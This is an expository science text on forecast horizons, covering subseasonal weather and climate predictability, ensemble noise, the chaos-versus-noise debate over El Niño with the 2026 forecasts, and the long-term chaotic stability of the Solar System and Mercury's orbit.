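Climatology gives each of the five ranges a probability of 20 percent. A forecaster who could reliably shift these to 32, 26, 20, 14 and 8 percent in some weeks, and to the same numbers in reverse order in others, would score about 0.12, close to the best temperature results. The warmest range would then be four times as likely as the coldest, or vice versa, but any outcome would remain possible.

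Small improvements of this kind are hard to achieve. In a real-time ECMWF competition in autumn 2025, an entry based on the method came first for all three quantities in both weeks, ahead of 34 other teams. For rainfall, the models of all six weather services in the comparison did worse than the climatology, even after correction. In November the entry also warned of a severe cold spell in the eastern United States in mid-December, though a single success is little evidence of how good a probability forecast is.

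None of this contradicts the two-week limit, which applies to forecasting the paths of individual weather systems. The method improves probability forecasts of weekly averages, and much of the improvement comes from removing errors that the models make repeatedly.

### Why averages and the climate are more predictable

Averaging helps when part of the weather changes slowly. Suppose that a slow influence, such as an unusually warm ocean, makes a region warmer or cooler by typically 1 °C for weeks at a time, while passing weather systems change the temperature by typically 4 °C. Variance depends on the squares of these sizes, so the slow influence accounts for only 1/(1 + 16), or 6 percent, of the variance in daily temperature, and a daily forecast based on it alone would be poor even if it were known perfectly.

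Over a week, warm and cold spells partly cancel. If the weather changes enough in three days to count as an independent sample, a week contains about 2.3 samples, and the variation due to passing weather falls from 16 to 16/2.3, or about 7. The slow influence then accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in weekly averages. If the slow influence lasts for a 30-day month, which contains ten samples, it accounts for 38 percent of the variation in monthly averages.

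Averaging the weather over a longer period removes much of the unpredictable variation, so a larger share of what remains may be predictable, but it gives no new information about any particular day. A forecast of the average may be enough for a power company that needs to know how much fuel to buy, but it is useless for choosing the date of a wedding. Longer averages also help only if something slow influences the weather and the forecaster knows its state. The best-known example of such an influence is El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific.

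A forecast can also concern the climatology itself. Nobody can predict the temperature in Paris on a given day next July, but July will be warmer than January because the Sun will be higher, and predicting that doesn't require today's weather. Sensitive dependence limits only what Lorenz called predictions of the first kind, which depend on the starting state, and not predictions of the second kind, which concern the response to a change in outside conditions.

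Lorenz's three equations of 1963 illustrate the second kind of predictability. At ρ = 28, the variable z averages about 23.5 over a long run, whatever the starting state. Heating the fluid more strongly, so that ρ rises to 29, raises the average by about one unit. We can calculate this change from the equations, even though ordinary measurements are too imprecise to predict the value of z 50 time units from now. Quanta Magazine's *The Climate Change Paradox* (2025) describes the same contrast in the Earth's climate, where the weather is chaotic but the response to change is comparatively simple.

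Greenhouse gases similarly change the outside conditions, by reducing the heat that escapes to space. Better knowledge of today's weather would not improve a forecast of the average temperature in the 2080s. The uncertainty comes from future emissions and model error, for example in how clouds respond to warming. For the same reason, success with daily weather doesn't guarantee success with climate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that AI models trained on simplified data may respond wrongly to changed conditions, and cite simple experiments in which models with missing variables did. Chaos still affects forecasts over shorter periods, because the average of a single year or decade includes chance variations that may hide a small change.

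### Why forecasters add noise on purpose

Ensemble members that share the same model error tend to spread too little, as Aksoy found with the logistic map. Weather services therefore often add random disturbances to the model as well as to the starting state.

The disturbances represent processes too small for the model's grid. A model with a 40-km grid cannot represent individual storm clouds, so a formula called a parametrization estimates their combined effect in each grid box. A traditional parametrization always gives the same estimate for the same large-scale conditions, but a box might contain five storm clouds on one occasion and eight on another under those same conditions. A stochastic parametrization picks a possible number at random, using different random draws for each ensemble member.

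There is a simple test of whether the amount of noise is right. In a perfect ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member. If the members vary around their expected value with variance v, the average of N members has a variance of v/N, and the real weather differs from that average with a mean square of

v + v/N = v(1 + 1/N).

With 50 members, the typical error of the ensemble average should therefore be only 1 percent larger than the spread of the members. If errors over many forecasts are much larger than that, the ensemble is overconfident. Suppose uncertain starting states contribute a variance of 3 to the forecast error and unresolved clouds contribute a variance of 1. An ensemble without noise has a spread of √3, or 1.7, while its typical error is about 2. Adding noise with a variance of 1 raises the spread to match the error. Noise cannot correct an error that always goes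 in the same direction, so methods such as that of Guan and colleagues remain useful.

ECMWF introduced noise of this kind in October 1998, at first by multiplying the combined effect of all the parametrizations by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5. Roberto Buizza, Martin Miller and Tim Palmer reported in 1999 that this increased the spread of the ensemble and improved its probability forecasts, including those for rain.

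Noise has a smaller effect on the forecast horizon. In their main experiments, Selz and colleagues used a stochastic parametrization of storm clouds, with different random noise in each run. When they replaced it with a deterministic one, the horizon lengthened by 5 to 10 percent, or roughly a day, but only if the initial differences were small. The extra day is probably an artifact of the model, because a deterministic formula on a 40-km grid leaves out real variation between clouds.

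AI models also use noise to keep their forecasts sharp. A network trained to minimize squared error tends to blur its forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. A network that receives random numbers and is trained to give accurate probabilities can produce a different sharp forecast for each set of numbers. ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS-ENS, works this way. NeuralGCM receives new noise at every time step.

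Chen and colleagues tested how well this works over five days by comparing 50-member AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In three of the four AI models, the spread at wavelengths of 4,000 km and more was too small at first, but it caught up with the spread in ECMWF's ensemble within about 12 hours and then grew at the same rate. The AI models used quite different kinds of noise, so the kind of noise seems to matter little for large weather systems, much as in the turbulence models.

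The kind of noise matters more at small scales. AIFS-ENS and GenCast, a Google model, use noise that is independent from point to point, and both built up too much energy in their smallest features. NeuralGCM uses smoother noise, but its winds had too little energy at scales of a few hundred kilometres. Chen and colleagues trace this to the noise added at the start of the forecast. They tested only one start date and compared the spread with that of another ensemble rather than with the actual errors.

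## El Niño: chaos or random forcing

Seasonal forecasts depend on slow influences on the weather. The strongest is El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every three to eight years. How far ahead forecasters can predict El Niño depends on why it is irregular, which scientists have disputed since the 1980s. One explanation is that the ocean and atmosphere interact chaotically. The other is that random winds disturb a system that would otherwise settle down.

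### How an El Niño develops

The surface of the tropical Pacific is normally 4 to 5 °C warmer in the west than in the east (Panja and Burgers, *Predictability of El Niño as a Nonlinear Stochastic Limit Cycle*). The trade winds blow westwards along the equator and push warm water towards Indonesia, while cold water rises in the east. The thermocline, the boundary between the warm surface water and the cold water below, is therefore deeper in the west.

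If the east warms a little, the temperature difference shrinks and the trade winds weaken. Warm water then spreads back eastwards and the thermocline there sinks, warming the surface further. But the weaker winds also send slow waves westwards through the ocean. These reflect off the western edge of the Pacific and return months later, raising the thermocline in the east and cooling the surface. The cooling can overshoot into La Niña, the cold counterpart of El Niño. Scientists call the whole cycle the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, or ENSO.

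The simplest model of this cycle has one equation for the temperature T of the eastern Pacific, measured from its normal value:

dT/dt = cT(t) − bT(t − τ).

The first term is the immediate warming feedback and the second is the cooling that arrives after a delay τ. *The El Niño Stochastic Oscillator* (Burgers, 1997) shows how sensitive the behaviour is to the balance between them. With c = 2 and b = 4 per year and a delay of six months, the swings grow, with a period of about three years. With c = 2.4, b = 2.8 and a delay of under four months, the period is four years and the swings die away. Both sets of values are physically reasonable. The growing cycle sustains itself once something limits its growth, whereas something must keep restarting the decaying one.

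### Chaos driven by the seasons

*A Theory for El Niño and the Southern Oscillation* (Cane and Zebiak, 1985) presented a model in which El Niño returned at irregular intervals without random input. *El Niño Chaos* (Tziperman, Stone and colleagues, 1994) proposed that the seasons cause the irregularity. The winds and the ocean affect each other most in spring and early summer and least at the end of the year, so the seasonal cycle disturbs the slower El Niño cycle at regular intervals.

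Tziperman (2001), in *ENSO's irregularity and phase locking*, compares El Niño's response to the yearly cycle of seasons to a pendulum pushed at regular intervals. The time a pendulum takes to swing depends slightly on how far it swings, so its swing can adjust until it fits the rhythm of the pushes, for example with one swing for every three pushes. El Niño would then return exactly every three years. When the pushes or the pendulum's nonlinearity are strong enough, several such rhythms are possible under the same conditions, but all are unstable. The pendulum then moves chaotically, following one rhythm for a while before jumping to another.

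The corresponding equation for El Niño is

dh/dt = aA[h(t − τ₁)] − bA[h(t − τ₂)] + c cos(ωt),

where h is the departure of the eastern thermocline from its normal depth. The first term represents waves that soon warm the east, the second represents the waves that cool it later, and the third is the seasonal cycle. The function A levels off when h is large, which limits the swings. Its slope near h = 0 measures how strongly the ocean and atmosphere affect each other. As the slope increases, the solutions lock to the seasons and then become chaotic.

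The chaos explanation relies only on the seasons and the known feedbacks. The same mechanism appears in the Zebiak–Cane model, which forecasters used for many years. In another model, described in *Interactions between the seasonal cycle and the Southern Oscillation* (1994), chaos appeared as the strength of the seasonal cycle approached its observed value.

However, Kleeman, in *Stochastic theories for the irregularity of ENSO*, reports that when Fei-Fei Jin, David Neelin and Michael Ghil varied the constants of a similar model in 1994, its cycle usually locked to a whole number of years and became chaotic only for values in between. Chaos of this kind also tends to favour a few periods that are simple multiples of a year, whereas the observed record has one broad peak at around four years.

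El Niño tends to peak around December. Tziperman notes that linear models, which cannot be chaotic, also produce this timing, so it does not favor the chaos explanation. At the peak, new warming waves must balance cooling waves that started about six months earlier. The winds respond more strongly to El Niño in early summer than in December, so the weak early event can produce cooling waves about as large as the warming waves from the strong December event. This balance could not occur if the event peaked in summer.

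### A damped system driven by random winds

*The optimal growth of tropical sea surface temperature anomalies* (Penland and Sardeshmukh, 1995) argues from observations between 1950 and 1990 that the tropical Pacific and Indian Oceans behave like a stable linear system. Left alone, every disturbance would die out, and the patterns that matter for El Niño would decay in four to eight months. Random forcing by the atmosphere keeps creating new disturbances.

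A large El Niño can still grow in such a system. If a disturbance consists of two patterns that mostly cancel each other and one fades faster, they cancel less, so the total grows for a while even though both patterns are shrinking. In an example from Tziperman, one pattern decays ten times as fast as the other, and the disturbance more than triples before it fades.

The random forcing has to be large in scale to do this. Richard Kleeman and Andrew Moore showed in 1997 how to calculate which pattern of forcing disturbs an El Niño model most. In one model, this pattern quickly produced winds like those of a westerly wind burst, a short spell of strong eastward winds near the equator, against the trade winds. Such bursts often accompany the Madden–Julian Oscillation, the travelling region of tropical rain that also helps subseasonal forecasts. According to Kleeman, nobody can predict their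 timing and strength more than a month ahead.

Without noise, that model produced a regular oscillation that died away. With noise of the right pattern, it produced irregular events that often peaked in December, with a realistic spread of periods. Changing the strength of the noise by orders of magnitude did not change the character of the result. This is a considerable advantage over the chaos explanation, which works only for some values of the constants.

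### How damping sets the horizon

The simplest damped, noise-driven system has a single variable:

dx/dt = −γx + noise,

where the noise is independent from moment to moment and γ is the rate at which x would decay without it. The best forecast from a starting value x(0) is x(0)e^(−γt), because the future noise averages zero. If the long-run variance of x is S, the variance of these forecasts, over all starting values, is Se^(−2γt). The remaining variance, S(1 − e^(−2γt)), comes from noise that arrives after the forecast begins. The predictable share of the variance is therefore

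e^(−2γt).

If the decay time 1/γ is eight months, half the variance is predictable 8 × (ln 2)/2 = 2.8 months ahead, a quarter 5.5 months ahead, and 5 percent a year ahead.

The strength of the noise does not appear in the formula because the tolerance is a fraction of the climatological variance. Doubling the random pushes doubles both the typical forecast error and the swings in x, so their ratio stays the same. If a user instead needed the temperature to within half a degree, stronger noise would shorten the horizon.

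This system is not chaotic, because its Lyapunov exponent is −γ. Forecasts fail only because the forecaster does not know the future noise, as with the particle in the double well.

El Niño oscillates as well as decaying, so Burgers used two variables:

x(n+1) = ax(n) − by(n) + noise

y(n+1) = bx(n) + ay(n) + noise

Each step is a month, and x is the Niño-3.4 index, which measures how far the surface temperature in a central strip of the equatorial Pacific departs from normal. Burgers left y unidentified, but in a closely related model it represents the depth of the warm layer in the western Pacific. The constants a and b rotate the state and shrink it slightly. Fitted to the record from 1951 to 1995, they give a period of 47 months and a decay time of 18 months, each uncertain by about six months. The rotation loses no information, so a forecaster who knows both x and y exactly could predict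 half the variance about 6.2 months ahead.

### Timing errors in a steady oscillation

Noise affects a self-sustained cycle differently. If a random burst of wind makes one event unusually strong, the system returns to its usual range of strengths. But if the wind makes the event come early, nothing restores the original timing, and the next event tends to be early too. The timing errors add up like the steps of a random walk.

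Suppose noise typically shifts the timing of a steady four-year cycle by six months per cycle. The typical error is then six months after one cycle, a year after four and 18 months after nine. For a simple wave, the predictable share of the variance after n cycles is e^(−s²n), where s is the typical shift per cycle expressed as an angle. Six months is an eighth of a cycle, or 0.79 radians, so the predictable share falls to half after about four and a half years. Halving the shifts would extend this to 18 years, so the strength of the noise matters a great deal here, unlike in the damped system.

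Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Temporal horizons in forecasting* that small model errors eventually spoil forecasts of steady cycles too. If the model has the wrong period, the forecast error grows in proportion to time even without noise, as in Poincaré's example of the two minor planets.

El Niño may be a self-sustained cycle that noise disturbs, which would combine parts of both explanations. Panja and Burgers fitted such a model to surface temperatures and thermocline depths, and it reproduced the observed tendency of El Niños to be stronger than La Niñas. A linear system driven by bell-curve noise of fixed strength cannot do that, because it produces warm and cold departures of the same size equally often. Noise that strengthens during an El Niño might produce the difference, however. Kleeman gives physical reasons to expect this strengthening, since large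 tropical storms form mainly over warm water.

In *(Un)predictability of strong El Niño events*, Guckenheimer, Timmermann and colleagues (2017) found a case in which the two explanations are hard to separate. Their model can either oscillate with strong El Niños or move chaotically without them. Weak noise or weak seasonal forcing makes it switch between the two, so nobody could predict the timing of strong events decades ahead.

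### What better ocean data would be worth

If El Niño is chaotic, more accurate measurements of the ocean should keep extending forecasts. In simulations that Kleeman reviews, errors grow over years in chaotic models without random forcing and over months in models driven by noise. If errors doubled once a year, each tenfold improvement in the measurements would add 3.3 years to the forecasts.

In a damped system, the initial error shrinks. Suppose that the variance of the initial error is a tenth of the climatological variance and the decay time is eight months. The variance of the forecast error then reaches half the climatological variance after 2.4 months. With perfect initial measurements, it would take 2.8 months, less than two weeks longer.

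Measuring something new could help more. In Burgers's model, forecasts based only on the latest surface temperature correlate with the outcome at above 0.6 for about five months. Also knowing y exactly could extend this to about nine months. Burgers estimated y from earlier temperatures and reached six months, or seven and a half after allowing for the seasons. Measurements below the surface could therefore be valuable under either explanation. The disagreement is over whether the gains stop once forecasters know all the slow variables reasonably well.

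### Tests on the record and with wind bursts

*ENSO dynamics* (2012) tested the eastern Pacific temperature record for chaos in a few variables and found none. The paper then ran a delay equation similar to the one above. Without noise, the equation passed the test for simple deterministic behaviour, and with noise it behaved like the real record. This is evidence that chaos in a few slow variables is not the whole explanation. It does not show that the slow cycle would die out without noise, because a noisy self-sustained cycle might also fail the test. Burgers considered the record far too short to distinguish chaos from noise, which is difficult even with much longer records.

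Wind bursts allow a more direct test. Kleeman describes a 2004 experiment by Matthieu Lengaigne and colleagues with a detailed model of the ocean and atmosphere. Forecasts that started from almost the same state differed widely in whether an El Niño developed. When the researchers added a brief burst of westerly wind, the whole ensemble shifted markedly towards strong El Niños.

Something similar may have happened in 1997. Kleeman's forecasting model predicted a warming in every run from January to April, but the predicted size jumped between the February and March runs. A strong westerly wind had blown near the International Date Line in the first half of March. Even the later forecasts underestimated the event, which became one of the strongest of the century.

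Chaotic systems are also sensitive to disturbances, so the sensitivity alone doesn't rule out chaos. But the speed favours the noise explanation, because ordinary winds can change the forecast for the same year, whereas slow chaos would need years to amplify a small error. Wind bursts may not be the most important kind of noise, though. A 2025 study by Liang and colleagues found a more sustained effect from atmospheric variations linked to the North Pacific Meridional Mode, a pattern of sea temperatures and winds north of the equator. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Precursors, Pathways, and State-Dependent Reliability of Long-range ENSO Prediction*.

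### The drop in skill in spring

El Niño forecasts lose skill quickly when they run through the northern spring. In the record that Burgers studied, the January temperature correlates at about 0.8 with the temperature six months earlier, while the August temperature correlates at only about 0.2.

The noise explanation accounts for this fairly naturally. The temperature's year-to-year variance in April is only about a third of that in December, so random winds of a given strength hide more of what remains of the signal. But this explanation requires the damping or the noise to change with the seasons. When Burgers ran his model 500 times for 45 years each with constant damping and noise, the months never differed as much as they do in the real record. Both explanations therefore require the seasonal cycle, though it need not produce chaos.

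Part of the spring drop in forecast skill comes from information that older models left out. *Explainable El Niño predictability from climate mode interactions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended a two-variable model of El Niño with eight indices of temperature patterns in the Indian and Atlantic Oceans and in the Pacific away from the equator. The extended model's forecasts kept a correlation above 0.5 for 16 months, whatever month they started in. When the researchers left out the starting states of the other regions, most of the improvement disappeared. The El Niño of 1986–87, for example, could then be predicted only six months ahead instead of 18.

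### Forecasts more than a year ahead

Averaged over the year, the forecasts of Zhao and colleagues had a correlation of more than 0.5 with observations at 18 months. When the researchers fitted the model without the years they were forecasting, the forecasts remained useful for 17 months. A correlation of 0.5 means that the forecasts account for only a quarter of the variance, so many of them were poor. Even so, it is higher than the 0.37 that a single pattern with an 18-month decay time would give at 18 months.

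These results are consistent with the noise explanation. Each of Penland and Sardeshmukh's patterns decays within eight months, but a combination of several can keep growing for longer, so they had put the limit at 15 to 18 months. Zhao and colleagues' model also includes random forcing, and a 43,000-year simulation reproduced the irregularity of the real cycle.

Mao and colleagues found similar skill in a much more detailed model. They examined retrospective forecasts for 1970 to 2019, with 20 ensemble members per start date. Forecasts started in August retained useful skill for December of the following year, 16 months later, and matched the skill of Zhao and colleagues' model.

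All members of an ensemble began with the same ocean state and differed only by small disturbances in the atmosphere. The ensembles were overconfident for strong events, which would be expected if they left out an important source of uncertainty. Errors in the starting state of the ocean are an obvious candidate, but errors in the model could have the same effect. Mao and colleagues suggest improving both the starting state of the Pacific and how the model links it with other oceans.

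*Diffusion Models Bridge Deep Learning and Physics in ENSO Forecasting* (2025) reports a correlation above 0.5 for up to 26 months with an AI model tested on 1980 to 2021, well beyond Penland and Sardeshmukh's limit. If this skill holds up on future events, random winds must matter less than the noise-driven models imply. But the test period contains only about ten cycles, and Burgers warned that tuning a model on a short record can greatly exaggerate its skill. The AI model also did worse on the great El Niño of 1997–98 and captured it better once it had temperatures from March to August 1997, as we would expect if that spring's winds were decisive.

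*Distillation and Interpretability of Ensemble Forecasts of ENSO Phase using Entropic Learning* (2026), which looked for conditions shared by the El Niño events in its test period, gives another reason for caution. Only small regions showed a high correlation 18 and 24 months before the events, but the familiar warming of the tropical Pacific stood out three and six months before.

The AI model's skill also fell after 2000. This could have happened without any change in El Niño. In 15-year stretches simulated with Burgers's model, the lead time at which the correlation fell to 0.6 varied by chance between about four and eight months, even though the forecasts used the correct constants. Flugel, Chang and Penland (2004), in *The role of stochastic forcing in modulating ENSO predictability*, found a more specific cause in a 1,000-year simulation. Forecasts remained skillful well beyond a year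 in decades when the noise had a pattern that strongly excited El Niño, and lost skill quickly in other decades.

On balance, the evidence favours random forcing as the main limit on forecasts over the first year, but it does not settle whether the underlying cycle is damped or sustains itself. That question matters more for longer forecasts, because a self-sustained cycle would keep some of its rhythm after a damped one had lost it. *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction Methods in Climate Data Analysis* (2009) takes a reasonable middle position, in which noise can start an event in a weakly damped system while the build-up of warm water and the seasons help set its timing.

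### Forecasts of the 2026 El Niño

The El Niño of 2026 began under promising conditions for forecasting. Mao and colleagues found that, among forecasts started in February, the best began during a La Niña, when the surface was still cool but plenty of warm water was stored below it in the western Pacific. Early 2026 was broadly similar. The Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026), an update from the US government's forecasters, shows a cool surface across most of the equatorial Pacific until February. Below the surface, heat had been building up in the central and eastern Pacific since mid-December.

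In late June, *NOAA Forecasts El Niño 2026 Could Reach Super Status by October* (Webb, 2026) reported that the US agency considered a "super" El Niño possible within about four months. The term usually means a Niño-3.4 index of at least +2 °C. The index had reached +2.1 °C by the bulletin of 8 October, so the warning was correct, though saying that something could happen is not a demanding forecast.

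Predicting the exact strength was harder, even at very short range. The Climate Prediction Center's October *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) gave probabilities that a three-month average would reach +2.5 °C, higher than in any event since 1950. The Center's 12 November *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) revised those probabilities.

| Three months | Chance given on 8 October | Chance given on 12 November | Position at the end of November |
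|---|---|---|---|
| September–November | 54% | not given | probably just missed |
| October–December | 83% | about 60% | close to the threshold |
| November–January | 70% | about 60% | undecided |

The index was about +2.1 °C in September and +2.5 °C in October, so November would have had to reach +2.9 °C to bring the first average up to the threshold. The last weekly value of the month was +2.4 °C. A miss does not show that a probability of 54 percent was wrong, but the drop from 83 to 60 percent in five weeks, even as the index rose, shows how uncertain the peak remained.

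Forecasters were much more confident that the El Niño would last through the winter. Keating (2026), in *‘Simply staggering’*, reported in early November that it would probably peak in December. The World Meteorological Organization's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) put the chance of El Niño conditions at nearly 100 percent until March 2027, 90 percent for February to April and 80 percent for March to May.

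The successful June forecast came after the difficult spring months, when the warming was already under way, so it provides little evidence about claims of skill more than a year ahead. Testing those claims for a peak in December 2026 requires forecasts issued before December 2025, when the heat below the surface had not yet built up.

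## The Solar System: chaos with very little noise

Very little disturbs the planets, whereas random winds can change an El Niño forecast within weeks. The planets move through nearly empty space, and gravity accounts for almost all of their motion, so astronomers know the governing equations far better than weather forecasters know theirs. But the planets' motion is still chaotic, so forecasts of their positions fail within about 100 million years, although their orbits will probably keep much the same shape for billions of years.

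### How nearly regular orbits can be chaotic

Each planet follows an ellipse around the Sun. The eccentricity of an ellipse measures how elongated it is, from 0 for a circle to nearly 1 for a long, thin orbit. Earth's eccentricity is now about 0.02 and Mercury's is about 0.2. The pull of the other planets slowly turns each ellipse, changes its eccentricity and tilts its plane. Mercury's ellipse turns by 5.58 seconds of arc a year and completes a full turn in about 230,000 years, while Jupiter's turns by 4.25 seconds a year and takes about 305,000 years.

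In the 1770s Joseph-Louis Lagrange and Laplace described these changes as a sum of steady cycles that would continue much the same forever. Around 1840 Urbain Le Verrier found that the terms they had left out could matter. Some of these terms have a combination of the turning rates in the denominator, so they become very large when the rates nearly match. In such a match, called a resonance, small pulls act in the same direction for a long time instead of cancelling.

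A resonance behaves much like a pendulum. If the two cycles match closely enough, the angle between them swings back and forth. Otherwise, it keeps turning in one direction. At the boundary between these two kinds of motion, the pendulum comes almost to rest upside down, and a tiny difference determines whether it goes over the top or falls back. Other planets keep disturbing the resonance, so it can cross the boundary repeatedly and at irregular intervals. *Applying Astronomical Solutions and Milanković Forcing in the Earth Sciences* (2024) uses a driven pendulum to illustrate this sensitivity and adds that overlapping resonances are critical in the Solar System.

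The elliptical orbits of Earth and Mars, for example, turn at slightly different rates, which produces a cycle of about 2.4 million years. Their orbital planes also turn at different rates, which produces a cycle of about 1.2 million years, so the ratio of the two cycles is close to 2 to 1. *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions* (Zeebe and Hernandez, 2025) reports that, in detailed models, this 2-to-1 resonance replaced a 1-to-1 resonance about 50 million years ago.

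### A tenfold error every 10 million years

The astronomer Jacques Laskar found in 1989 that the orbits of the inner planets (Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars) are chaotic, as he describes in *Is the Solar System stable?* (2012). A direct calculation that included Mercury needed time steps of about half a day, so it was too slow for the computers of the time. Laskar therefore averaged over the planets' movement along their orbits, which left equations only for the slow changes in the orbits. These equations had 153,824 terms but allowed steps of 500 years, so a computer could cover 200 million years in a few hours. They gave a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. In 1992 Gerald Sussman and Jack Wisdom confirmed this value with a direct calculation over 100 million years.

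Laskar illustrates the result with an initial error of 15 metres in the Earth's position. The error grows about tenfold every 10 million years, so after T million years it is

d = 15 × 10^(T/10) metres.

| Time ahead | Error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 15.003 metres |
| 1 million years | 19 metres |
| 10 million years | 150 metres |
| 50 million years | 1,500 kilometres |
| 100 million years | 150 million kilometres |

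The last error equals the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so the Earth could be anywhere on its orbit. To forecast 200 million years ahead with the same final error, an astronomer would need to know the Earth's present position to 1.5 billionths of a metre. The exact growth rate matters less. Tenfold growth in 10 million years corresponds to a Lyapunov time of 4.3 million years. A Lyapunov time of 5 million years would extend the horizon by only about 15 million years.

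Chaos adds about 3 millimetres to the error over 1,000 years, and the Earth travels 15 metres in half a millisecond. Astronomers can therefore predict eclipses centuries ahead as if the planets were not chaotic. Errors in the measured speeds matter more over such times, but their effect grows only steadily, as in Poincaré's example of the two minor planets. The Earth's slightly varying rotation is a harder problem, because it makes the places that will be facing the Sun during a distant eclipse less certain than the eclipse's timing.

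### Why the Lyapunov time is not the time to disaster

The Solar System is about 4.5 billion years old, so it has lasted about 900 Lyapunov times. The Lyapunov time measures how quickly two almost identical Solar Systems diverge, not how far either one moves from its present arrangement. If the chaotic motion stays within a narrow range of orbits, the planets can avoid collision and ejection even though forecasts of their motion fail.

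The giant planets too have a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years, according to *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (2008). Yet Norman Murray and Matthew Holman estimated in 1999 that chaos would take about 10¹⁸ years, or 200 billion Lyapunov times, to destabilize Uranus. It is also uncertain whether the giant planets are chaotic. *Are numerical theories irreplaceable?* (2017) cites a 2007 study by Wayne Hayes that found their motion chaotic from some starting states and regular from others, all consistent with the observations.

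Other planetary systems can behave in the same way. *Eccentricities and inclinations are decoupled in super-Earth systems* (2026) describes simulated systems that had a nonzero Lyapunov exponent but whose orbits changed almost as regularly as they would without chaos.

Mercury's orbit can change much more. In 2008 Laskar ran his averaged equations 1,000 times over 5 billion years and found that, over periods longer than 500 million years, the eccentricities of the inner planets wandered much like random walks. Mercury could hit Venus only if its eccentricity rose above 0.7, which would happen most easily through a resonance with Jupiter. If the rotation of Mercury's ellipse slows to match that of Jupiter's, Jupiter's pull keeps acting on it from the same side and can steadily stretch it.

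### The odds for Mercury

Laskar and Gastineau (2009), in *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth*, calculated 2,501 possible futures of the Solar System without averaging the equations of motion. Each run covered 5 billion years and started from a state consistent with what astronomers know. In about 1 percent of the runs, Mercury's orbit became highly elongated, and in many of these Mercury then hit Venus or the Sun.

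In one run, Mars's orbit also became elongated, and Mars passed within 800 kilometres of the Earth about 3.34 billion years from now, according to Science News' *Solar system's future could be bumpy*. Laskar and Gastineau ran 201 variations from shortly before this encounter. Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them, Venus hit the Earth in 18, and Mercury hit it in one. In five others, Mars left the Solar System. These counts are not odds for the real Earth, because all 201 runs began in a Solar System whose orbits had already become unstable. One such case in 2,501 runs is compatible with true odds from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 450.

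Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics*, added two sets of 2,750 runs. In one set they shifted Mercury's starting position by random amounts of about a centimetre, and in the other they spaced the positions 10 centimetres apart. Two earlier sets, including Laskar and Gastineau's, brought the total to 9,601. The chance that Mercury's orbit becomes unstable was about 0.1 percent within 3 billion years and 1 percent within 5 billion. It rose tenfold every 2.1 billion years, which suggests that the same mechanism causes the instability throughout. The earliest instability came after 1.3 billion years.

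Instabilities within 2 billion years are too rare to count reliably this way. In *Rare Event Sampling Improves Mercury Instability Statistics*, Abbot, Webber and colleagues (2021) concentrated computing time on the runs most likely to become unstable, and estimated the chance of an instability in that period at about 1 in 10,000. The trend in the 9,601 runs gives 1 in 3,000. Both figures are based on very few early instabilities, so the difference is not surprising.

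Better measurements would not reveal which of these futures is the real one. *Reduced solar quadrupole moment compensates for lack of asteroids* (2025) points out that shifting Mercury's starting position by a few centimetres can determine whether, in a simulation, all the planets survive for 5 billion years or Mercury leaves the Solar System. But the overall odds hardly depend on how a researcher chooses the small shifts, because the chaos soon spreads the runs over the same range of orbits. Astronomers can therefore use many runs to estimate the odds of an event billions of years ahead, much as weather forecasters use ensembles to estimate the odds of rain.

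The odds of a collision are far more sensitive to some model errors. General relativity adds 0.43 arcseconds a year to the rate at which Mercury's elliptical orbit turns. Leaving it out lowers the rate by about 8 percent, from 5.58 to 5.15 arcseconds a year, which is closer to Jupiter's 4.25. In runs that used only Newton's laws, the chance of a collision within 5 billion years was 60 percent, compared with about 1 percent when relativity was included.

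Most other details of the model matter little. Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues included only the Sun and the eight planets, while Laskar and Gastineau also included Pluto, the Moon, tides and the Sun's slightly flattened shape, but the odds of instability in the two studies were statistically the same. An earlier set of 1,008 runs that used eight-day time steps showed significantly more instabilities between about 4 and 4.75 billion years, probably because the steps were too long.

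Researchers now use such statistics to test new calculation methods. *Mean-element Parareal* (2026) introduces a method that splits a long run among many processors. Single trajectories cannot be compared beyond about 100 million years, so the test used 16 runs of a billion years each. Mercury's highest eccentricity averaged 0.316 with the new method and 0.324 with the old one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Sixteen runs are too few to check a 1 percent risk, which requires at least 1,000.

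### Asteroids and the 60-million-year limit

The planets receive some disturbances that nobody can forecast. Geologists need to know how far back astronomers can calculate the eccentricity of the Earth's orbit despite these disturbances, because they can use its cycles to date sediments. The cycles affect the climate, which leaves traces of them in the sediments.

*Strong chaos induced by close encounters with Ceres and Vesta* (Laskar, Gastineau and colleagues, 2011) compared two pairs of simulations. One pair included the gravitational interactions of five large asteroids, and the other did not. Within each pair, the planets' starting positions differed by about 1.5 metres and the asteroids' by about 15 metres. The Earth's eccentricity could be calculated over about 60 million years with these interactions and nearly 70 million without them.

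The two largest asteroids, Ceres and Vesta, repeatedly pass close to other asteroids, which makes their orbits strongly chaotic. Their Lyapunov times are about 29,000 years for Ceres and 14,000 for Vesta. An error of 15 metres makes Vesta's position completely unknown after 200,000 years and that of Ceres after 400,000. Measuring them 10,000 times more precisely would add only about 130,000 years for Vesta and 270,000 for Ceres. Paris Observatory's *Strong chaos induced by Ceres and Vesta* (2011) therefore predicted that the NASA spacecraft about to visit both would not improve reconstructions of the Earth's orbit.

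The pulls of Ceres and Vesta are deterministic, but nobody can calculate them after half a million years, so they act like dynamical noise in a planetary forecast. As in the noisy doubling map, they set a minimum error. Shortening the forecast horizon by 10 million years is equivalent to starting with an error ten times larger, so this minimum is very roughly 15 metres in the planets' positions. Measuring the positions much more accurately than that would hardly extend the horizon.

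The limit is less strict for the past than for the future because rocks preserve evidence of the Earth's earlier orbits. Researchers can calculate many possible orbital histories and keep those that match the sediments. Zeebe and a colleague selected a solution this way, and Zeebe and Hernandez consider it reliable back to about 58 million years ago.

### Passing stars

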